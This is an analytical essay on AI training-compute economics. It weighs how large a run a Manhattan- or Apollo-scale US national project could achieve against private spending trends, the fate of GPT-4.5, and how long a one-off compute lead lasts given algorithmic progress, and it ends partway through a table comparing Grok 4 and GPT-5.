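Germany's failure to build an atomic bomb is harder to classify. Germany had excellent physicists, but its project involved only about 1,000 people, and it never obtained the MAUD report, which had reached both Washington and Moscow. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he would need, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg misjudged how much uranium a bomb required, never tried hard to find out, or did not want to build one.

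Nobody has matched the American crewed Moon landings, although the Soviet Union, the main rival, tried. It built a giant rocket, the N1, and launched it four times between 1969 and 1972, but every launch failed. The Americans had already won the race by the third attempt. In 1974 the Soviet government stopped the program, with more rockets under construction, because it saw too little value in landing second.

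## How far past the trend an AI project could go, and what it would cost

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the US could carry out if the government started a national AI project, pooled private companies' chips, and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They found that such a project could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the size of the largest run known at the time, which was for xAI's Grok 3.

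### From a budget to a training run

At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP in a year, which would be about $122 billion today. NASA's share peaked at 0.8% during Apollo, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho take the higher figure and assume that the government spends it every year for three years, $732 billion in all. The size of the run then follows:

*compute = money spent on chips × FLOP per second per dollar × seconds × share of top speed achieved*

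They assume that 80% of the budget buys hardware. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, delivers about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar, and they expect this figure to rise 30% with each year's chips. Three years of purchases would then provide 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.

A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips in a large run reach only about 40% of their top speed, but they work twice as fast if they store numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. Multiplying all this gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

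Berg and Ho also made a second estimate, starting from the chips American companies would buy anyway. They inferred from Nvidia's revenue that these companies already had $99 billion of AI hardware and would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the companies would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which Berg and Ho estimated would be enough for around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the same speed assumptions as the first estimate, the result would be closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹, almost exactly their headline figure.

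The two routes give similar answers because the market was already on course to spend about as much as Apollo. Much of the project's advantage would therefore come from putting everyone's chips under one organization. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, equivalent to about a year of progress.

### Power, trial runs and chip supply

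Electricity would be hardest to supply if the run took place at a single site. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Plants of more than 3 gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build. But power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first. The plants might cost only $8 billion. Berg and Ho conclude that the project would run short of chips before power.

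Berg and Ho's power estimate now looks much too low. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data center in Memphis that holds the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s and has 946 megawatts of power for its computers. At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need about 23 gigawatts, three times their estimate. They appear to have assumed that chips running at 40% of top speed draw only 40% of their maximum power. Epoch AI assumed about 75% of maximum power in its estimate for Grok 4.

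More efficient chips would reduce the requirement, but the project would probably still have to spread its run over several sites. The budget is more realistic, since twenty-four copies of Colossus 2 would cost about $860 billion, not far above the $732 billion that Berg and Ho allowed.

Berg and Ho have other doubts about their estimate. Developers normally do a series of trial runs before a much larger run, and more money can't easily speed these up. A government might start such a project only in a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, and Nvidia might then be unable to supply them. Even in peacetime, such a large order would push up the price of chips.

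### Private spending has passed Apollo's share

In 2026 four companies are spending far more than the national project would have. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives planned capital spending for the year of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of as much as $740 billion. In April the expected total for the largest cloud companies was still just under $700 billion, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

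| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion in today's economy | 0.4% |
| NASA during Apollo, peak year | $244 billion in today's economy | 0.8% |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | up to $740 billion | about 2.4% |
| All AI capital spending worldwide, 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | about 3% |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments by July 2026 | more than $5 billion | about 0.02% |

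The worldwide figure comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The comparison slightly overstates the companies' spending, because it includes warehouses, ordinary cloud services and buildings abroad. Even so, their spending as a share of GDP is about three times Apollo's and six times the Manhattan Project's.

A state project could still stand out by concentrating its chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI, probably the largest user among AI developers, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The top five developers together had about 6.1 million, and each had to divide its chips between research, training and serving customers. A project with 27 million chips and no customers could have devoted far more computing power to research and training than any of them.

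That difference is shrinking. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continues, companies will have bought the equivalent of roughly 130 million H100s by the end of 2027, and the imagined national project's 27 million would equal about a fifth of that. OpenAI expects its data centers to draw more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If they draw 12 gigawatts and are as efficient as Colossus 2, the company will have about 14 million H100 equivalents, about half as many as the national project.

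Single sites are catching up too. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's data center in Wisconsin should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-size training runs a month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days, using 8-bit numbers, it could do about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The national run would be six or seven times as large.

### What the United States has done instead

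In "IV. The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a much bigger government role. He expected the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, with a computing cluster costing a trillion dollars. His main reasons were that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should control such a powerful weapon. He was confident that the government would not leave the job to start-ups, but not that it would run the project well.

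The congressional commission proposed a Manhattan-style program in November of that year. The Genesis Mission, which followed, is instead meant to double the productivity of American science within a decade by giving researchers data, computing and AI tools.

The president's November 2025 order committed no money to the Genesis Mission, as AIP's *FYI* noted. The first $320 million or so came two weeks later (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). By July 2026, more than 15 agencies had joined and federal commitments had passed $5 billion (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

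In October, 11 companies promised another $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year.

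Genesis therefore spreads a modest sum over hundreds of projects, such as drug discovery and the design of weapon parts, whereas Berg and Ho's project would put a huge sum into one run. Federal commitments to Genesis come to about 2% of one year's spending at Apollo's share. Even this sum has caused friction, and Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has had to answer reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

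### GPT-4.5, a costly leap that disappointed

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is the best-documented case of an AI company paying for a much bigger model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low figures gives a cost of $130 million, the high figures $1.2 billion, and the midpoints about $480 million.

They also imply about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, or 15 times GPT-4's compute. An older Epoch AI table lists only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, marked as imprecise. If the larger estimate is right, GPT-4.5 was close to the trend for the biggest training runs, and Grok 3, released the same month, was probably bigger. GPT-4.5 was a leap mainly compared with other leading models, most of which used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

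GPT-4.5's training probably ran from May to September 2024, and took longer and needed more people than OpenAI had expected. OpenAI released it in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), many people had expected something called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build it.

OpenAI charged developers who used GPT-4.5 in their own software $75 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent it, 30 times the price of GPT-4o. In April it released the much cheaper GPT-4.1 and announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers, which it did in July, less than five months after the launch. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and that this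 was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and was better at many tasks, although its final training run probably used less compute. Post-training made this possible. In this stage, a developer trains a model further on particular skills after it has learned from a vast body of text. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute on the first stage, pre-training, as on post-training. Researchers then found ways to teach models to reason step by step, which made a little extra post-training very valuable.

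In Epoch AI's example, which uses round numbers, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI might have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But it would have needed more experiments, computing power and high-quality training problems than it had, and competition put pressure on it to release something soon. By You's estimate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size one would expect from earlier GPT generations, would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips for customers and research.

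Like the *Great Eastern*, GPT-4.5 worked, but too few people wanted it at the price. In GPT-4.5's case, though, a cheaper way to get the same ability appeared within months. Anyone planning a run far above trend takes the same risk, which grows with the time the run takes.

OpenAI did not cut its research budget, however. It spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and had projected about $9 billion for 2025. GPT-4.5's final training run accounted for perhaps a tenth of the 2024 spending.

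### Has the climb resumed?

Epoch AI expected OpenAI to go back to larger training runs with GPT-6, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pre-training. This forecast is hard to check, since developers of closed models have published little about their compute since early 2025.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost an estimated $490 million. Using Epoch AI's figures, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4.

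Later models have probably gone further. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an informal analysis by Nesov, estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in pre-training. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, disclosed in a May 2026 filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

If Nesov is right, the largest training runs are growing again, but slowly. Epoch AI now puts the trend since 2020 at fivefold growth a year, a little faster than the fourfold rate Berg and Ho used. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have led to a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, nearly four times Nesov's figure for Mythos 5.

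A shortage of chips may slow growth further. Leading developers have expanded faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of that supply at the end of 2025. If they kept growing a third faster than the total supply, they would have about 80% of it within five years, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply itself.

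How far ahead of its time a 2 × 10²⁹ run would be depends heavily on which of these paths continues, and also on when the project starts. Berg and Ho's scenario had three years of spending starting in 2025, but no such project started that year. A project that starts in 2027 would finish around the end of 2029. Better chips would raise their estimate for a project that buys its own hardware from 1.2 × 10²⁹ to about 2 × 10²⁹.

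| Growth of the largest run | Reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Project finishing at end of 2027 | Project finishing at end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year from Grok 3 | end of 2028 | 1 year ahead | 1 year behind |
| Fourfold a year from Grok 3 | August 2029 | about 1.5 years ahead | a few months behind |
| Nesov's forecast | 2031 | 3 to 4 years ahead | 1 to 2 years ahead |
| 2.5-fold a year from Mythos 5 | about 2032 | about 4 years ahead | about 2 years ahead |

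On the two faster paths, if a government started now and spent the same share of GDP as Apollo did, private companies would have matched its training run by the time it was done. The government could get well ahead only by spending much more or by taking over the companies' chips. On the slower paths it would still have a lead, because companies take longer to increase their compute by a given multiple when growth is slow.

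### Would a run far above trend pay?

A company deciding on such a run, like a shipbuilder, must judge whether the result will be worth more than the remaining cost. At Grok 4's cost per operation, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $196 billion. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, that would fall to around $100 billion by the end of 2027. These estimates are much lower than $732 billion because they cover only the use of the chips during the run, and their owner could use them for other work afterward.

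A project at five times Nesov's figure for Mythos 5, about a year's growth on the faster trend, would cost about $6.4 billion at Grok 4's rate. A company like Anthropic could afford that, since it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If the company keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue after paying to serve the customer, a margin Epoch AI thought plausible for OpenAI in 2024, it would need $12.8 billion in extra revenue to recover $6.4 billion. That would require revenue 19% above the third-quarter rate if the new model stayed ahead for a year, or 38% above it if rivals matched the model after six months.

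Anthropic's revenue has grown by more than that in a single quarter, so a leap of this size could pay for itself. But by the same reasoning, the $100 billion run would need $200 billion in extra revenue, about three times what Anthropic now earns in a year. Only a government that wanted the result for reasons other than revenue, or a company that expected AI to transform the economy, would have grounds to fund it.

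OpenAI has less money to risk on such a project. In the third quarter it had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It planned to spend about $50 billion on computing during the year. Its suppliers are also under financial strain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by five large cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

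When a long-term contract requires a company to pay for chips whether it uses them or not, a giant run costs it only what those chips would have earned elsewhere. That is currently a lot, because demand is high and rental prices had risen about 30% by May 2026. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, more than the three-year budget of Berg and Ho's national project, though over a longer period. But some commitments can be ended early. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for example, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice.

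### The giant model as a teacher

A very large model may be worth building even if few customers use it, because its developer can use it to produce training material for a smaller model, or train the smaller one to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The smaller model is faster and costs less to run. On this view, GPT-4.5's sales are the wrong measure of its value, and comparisons of final training runs may understate what its successors cost. Epoch AI raises the general question of whether a small model's compute should include the compute of the large model used to train it.

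OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic does the same with the $40 billion a year it currently spends on computing, serving customers costs it about $20 billion a year. A teacher model that cut this bill by a third would save enough to repay $6.4 billion in a year, without any new revenue.

There is little evidence that it works this way at the top of the field. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026, reportedly belonged to a new tier of models larger than its Opus line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its test results, suggests that the jump may have come from using more compute than the company's trend would predict, and may therefore be temporary.

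The next Opus model, 4.7, showed no such jump, and Anthropic said it fell on the trend from before Mythos Preview. In a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, one reader took this as a sign that Mythos had not sped up progress on the Opus models, but added that Anthropic might have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos. If so, the Opus line might have fallen behind its trend without the larger model, and the benefit would not show up as a jump.

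## How long a one-off lead in computing power lasts

If a developer pays for one training run far above trend and gets a useful model, its lead lasts until a follower's ordinary runs reach the same level. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how long that takes.

Let the follower's best run today have effective compute *C*, which grows by a factor of *g* each year. The leader's single run has *k* times as much. After *t* years the follower has *C* × *gᵗ*, so it draws level when *gᵗ* equals *k*, or

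*t = ln k ÷ ln g*

where ln is the natural logarithm. A tenfold lead over a follower that grows tenfold a year lasts exactly one year. This is a catch-up time, because the leader does nothing more after its big run.

Long leads are expensive because a lead's duration grows only with the logarithm of its size. A training run with a hundredfold lead in computing power costs about ten times as much as one with a tenfold lead but stays ahead only twice as long.

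### What the follower's growth includes

A follower's effective compute can grow because it spends more, because chips improve, or because algorithms and training data improve. These gains are easy to count twice. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. The fivefold growth already includes the higher spending and better chips, but not better algorithms.

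The usual estimate of how quickly language models come to need less compute is from Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used data on 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year.

| Follower | Yearly growth in compute | What that growth includes | *g*, with algorithms improving 2.8-fold | Time to match a 10-fold run | Time to match a 100-fold run |
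|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival on the recent trend | 5-fold | More spending, better chips, longer runs | 14 | 10.5 months | 21 months |
| Rival after a slowdown | 2.5-fold | More chips and better chips | 7 | 14 months | 28 months |
| Developer with a fixed budget | 1.49-fold | Better chips only | 4.2 | 19 months | 39 months |

The slowdown row applies if training runs grow only as fast as the computing power of the chips sold worldwide. Epoch AI's range for the fivefold trend is fourfold to sixfold, which changes the 10.5 months by less than a month either way.

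Berg and Ho expected that pooling American companies' chips would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. That would put the project six or seven months ahead of a rival that started level with the largest company and stayed on the recent trend. Berg and Ho described this gain as about a year of progress because they counted only compute.

### One splurge or a permanently larger budget

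If the leader always spends *k* times as much as the follower, and both grow at the same rate, the lag stays constant. The follower still needs ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years to reach the leader's present level, but by then the leader has also grown by a factor of *k*. With a tenfold budget and *g* at 14, the follower is always 10.5 months behind.

A single burst of extra spending gives the leader only those 10.5 months, and its tenfold advantage shrinks to 2.7-fold after six months. If it then returns to its old budget, and its ordinary runs are no bigger than its rival's, it cannot beat its own record any sooner than the rival can.

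When budgets grow at different rates, the follower catches a moving leader after

*t = ln k ÷ (ln g of the follower − ln g of the leader)*

and never catches one that grows as fast as it does. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If those rates continued from Anthropic's $40 billion a year and OpenAI's $50 billion, and both companies benefited equally from better chips and algorithms, Anthropic would draw level in about nine months.

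Some gaps are large and persistent. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If everyone's effective compute grew 14-fold a year, the formula would put those two at least ten months behind Anthropic. Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, Epoch AI finds. The comparison is loose, since other Chinese developers may have more compute and companies use much of theirs to serve customers. But the shorter lag is consistent with followers copying leaders.

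### How fast algorithms improve

The catch-up times depend heavily on the 2.8-fold figure, which is uncertain. Its 95% interval, a halving every 5 to 14 months, is equivalent to 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares Epoch AI's figure with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, guessed about fourfold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated threefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because *The Price of Progress* measured the fall in the cost of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, whereas Epoch AI measured savings in pre-training.

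Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

*capability = s × ln(compute) + b*

where *s* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate *s*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so developers needed a sixth as much compute each year for the same result. But *s* varied so much between the families that the estimates run from no improvement at all to 50-fold.

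Another difficulty is that some algorithms help large developers more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with recent innovations removed to measure each one's contribution. Most of the innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they gave less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

The team attributed most of the progress between 2012 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. Developers replaced an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and they found a better balance between model size and training data. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the team estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. An earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold.

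The choice of baseline matters for catching up because leaders and followers now both use transformers. A series of ever larger transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but makes no yearly progress when measured against an ordinary transformer. A follower cannot count on gains of this kind unless its compute also grows. If all algorithmic progress were like this, a follower would catch up only as fast as its raw compute grew.

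Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to doubt that the evidence supports that conclusion. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated the results to about 100,000 times as much compute. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in the training text. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounted for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. The Epoch AI essay's best guess for the rate of all software progress, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

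Followers may gain even faster than the field's leaders, because they know that the goal is possible, may learn the leader's methods, and can train on the leader's output. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimated how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls once somebody has reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median result was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

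These results are shaky because the yearly gain ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the level of capability, and because, as a critic pointed out in the comments, developers may have tuned later models to the tests. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up. Overall, Scher expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, helps a follower catch up much more than it helps it overtake the leader. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute. But according to the Epoch AI essay, a model trained this way does not exceed what the larger model made possible.

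The following table shows how many months each follower would need to match a tenfold run. Matching a hundredfold run would take each of them twice as long.

| Follower's growth in compute | No gain from algorithms | 2.1-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 17 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 30 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| 1.49-fold a year | 69 | 24 | 13 | 8 |

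A rival that follows the recent trend catches up within a year and a half under any of these assumptions. A developer with a fixed budget takes between eight months and almost six years, depending on the assumptions. A leader therefore gains a great deal by keeping its methods and its models' output from poorer followers, but much less by keeping them from a rival that can buy chips as fast as it does.

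### Why the gap in ability may shrink anyway

So far this section has measured a lead in effective compute, but the owner of that compute wants a better model. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a lead in compute will bring a shrinking advantage in model quality, because each further multiple of compute improves a model less.

They measure a model by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of a text. A lower loss is better. They use the formula

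*L(C) = A × C⁻ᵅ + L₀*

with *A* = 1070, *α* = 0.155 and *L₀* = 1.7. No amount of compute can push the loss below 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above that floor.

The model has a rich developer and a poor one, who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The poor developer never spends more, but gains from better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and better chips (1.4-fold), so its effective compute grows by *a* = 3.92. The rich developer also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows by *b* = 14. After *t* years the difference in loss is

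*gap = A × (aᵗ × C₀)⁻ᵅ − A × (bᵗ × C₀)⁻ᵅ*

where *C₀* is the compute they started with. The gap is zero at the start and opens as the rich developer pulls ahead. Then the rich developer gets close to the floor, where extra compute achieves little, while the poor developer still has most of its easy improvements to come. The gap is widest at

*t = ln(ln b ÷ ln a) ÷ (α × ln(b ÷ a))*

which is 3.3 years with these numbers. Putting the numbers into the gap equation gives a difference of 0.20 at the peak, 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the rich developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the poor one. By the twentieth it would need over $100 trillion for a run, so its spending would have to stop growing long before then.

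The date of the peak depends on when the poor developer's budget was last enough to train a leading model. The authors put that year at 2017 for a budget of $1,000, which places the peak in 2020. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, and the authors expect the peak for a budget of that size in the early to mid-2020s. These dates are sensitive to *α*. With an older estimate of 0.057, their equation places the peak about nine years after the budget was last enough, or around 2028 for a GPT-2 budget.

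The poor developer falls further behind in time even as the gap in loss shrinks. After ten years it reaches the loss that the rich developer had after 5.2 years, a lag of 4.8 years, and the lag grows by almost six months every year. But the lag matters less and less, as long as the loss measures what people care about.

Evidence from real models was sparse and mixed. On a test of general knowledge, models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best ones. But for models grouped by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing.

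### Test scores and task length

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson later helped to qualify their own conclusion. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that the gap closes on some measures of ability and persists on others, even when the models and budgets are the same. They call a measure "meek" if the gap eventually disappears and "mighty" if it does not. In symbols, a measure *P* is meek if

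*P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀) → 0*

as time passes, for any two growth rates *b* > *a* > 1.

Any measure with a ceiling is meek. A test score cannot exceed 100%, so a leader that approaches the ceiling runs out of room and followers close in. If a measure has no ceiling, the result depends on how fast it rises with compute. Provided that it grows smoothly enough, it is meek only if

*P(C) ÷ log log C → 0*

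as compute increases without limit. In words, it must grow more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The double logarithm appears because both developers' compute grows exponentially. Taking the logarithm of each gives two straight lines with different slopes, which keep moving apart. A second logarithm turns the ratio between the lines into a constant difference. If a measure grows exactly like log log *C*, the gap therefore settles at a fixed size, and if it grows faster, the gap stays open or widens.

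The double logarithm of compute grows extremely slowly. Raising compute from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP, a factor of ten billion, raises it only from about 3.8 to 4.2. Most measures that people would care about and that have no ceiling probably grow faster than this, so in practice it usually matters most whether a measure has a ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, this engineer will eventually see little difference between a very expensive model and a cheap one. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task with an acceptable risk of failure. Task length has no upper limit, so a model with more compute will remain more useful to this engineer.

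Both measures can come from the same error rate. If a model fails independently at each step of a long task with probability *ε*, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69 ÷ *ε* steps. That is 69 steps for a model that fails at 1% of steps and 693 for one that fails at 0.1%. A difference of 0.9 percentage points in the error rate therefore produces a tenfold difference in task length.

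The authors also sketch how this might look over time, using data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete. They assume that the leader's task length doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Their published constants give these results:

| Years after equal budgets | Success on a one-hour task, leader and follower | Longest task completed half the time, leader and follower |
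|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89% and 56% | 11 hours and 1.3 hours |
| 8 | 99.8% and 92% | 1,300 hours and 18 hours |
| 12 | nearly 100% and 99% | 154,000 hours and 250 hours |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and the theory does not fully match the data. Under the loss formula, halving the error rate requires about 90 times as much effective compute, which would take 22 months at the authors' growth rates. The length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, doubled in about a third of that time. Something other than falling loss must have contributed, perhaps the training on long tasks that developers added later.

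The right measure depends on the use. If the worry is that a follower could do one particular dangerous thing, such as guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, the ability has a threshold, and the leader's extra compute keeps it ahead only until others cross it. There may be no such threshold if the worry is how many targets an attacker can hit, or how quickly.

### What the calculations leave out

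All of these calculations assume that algorithmic progress reaches everyone. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading company may keep its data and methods secret, which would slow its followers. Their long-run result still holds if followers make some progress of their own, but reaching it could then take a very long time.

The *Meek Models* result also depends on training models to predict a fixed body of human text. That text contains a limited number of skills, so large models run out of new ones to learn. Models that learn by trial and error, or from data they produce themselves, can go beyond what people have written. A leader's model might then find better material to learn from than a follower's can. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds in such cases, and developers have moved strongly toward these training methods since GPT-4.5.

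A developer can also use extra compute to run more copies of a model instead of training a better one. If two companies have equally capable models, the one that can run ten times as many copies has an advantage. Fogelson and colleagues leave the economic effect of this to later research.

A tiny margin can decide a contest. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the leader wins all of it, even if the runner-up is only slightly worse. Researchers have found that programs for board games such as Hex keep getting stronger with more training compute, though returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program is worth almost nothing against people, though it may still decide a game against another program.

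## Measured leads between AI models

One of the first outlier projects in AI was also in board games. In October 2017 the Google laboratory DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind also trained a larger version for 40 days.

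Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, took about 3.1 × 10²³ in May 2020. If GPT-3 was on trend and the trend was fourfold growth a year, a leading run in October 2017, AlphaGo Zero's date, would have used about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero used about 40 times that, which equals 2.7 years of growth and is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. On Epoch AI's figures, nobody did a larger run until 2021. OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero is only about half as high, which would make GPT-3 the largest run up to that point in 2020.

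The lead in playing strength was shorter. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind's paper, Facebook released its own version of the method, ELF OpenGo. Facebook had trained the program on 2,000 graphics chips for about two weeks, and it won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. Leela Zero, a volunteer project, also passed professional strength during 2018. Its founder, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, estimated that one ordinary computer would need 1,700 years to repeat AlphaGo Zero's training, so volunteers shared the work among their home machines.

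In 2019 David Wu's KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 chips. It used at most 1.6 chip-years, compared with about 77 for ELF OpenGo. Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run cost about $35 million at Google's rental prices. At $3 per chip-hour, KataGo's training would have cost about $40,000.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so none of these programs could play against it, and the dates when they matched it are inferred from other games. Still, its compute record clearly outlasted its lead in ability. DeepMind had published its method, and other developers then found ways to use it with much less compute.

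### How much does compute explain?

xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month apart in 2025, are the clearest recent example of a mismatch between compute and ability among language models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The table uses Epoch AI's figures from May 2026 and adds two Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Release | Estimated compute, FLOP | Confidence in compute estimate | Index score | Error range |
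|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 | 144.4 to 154.3 |
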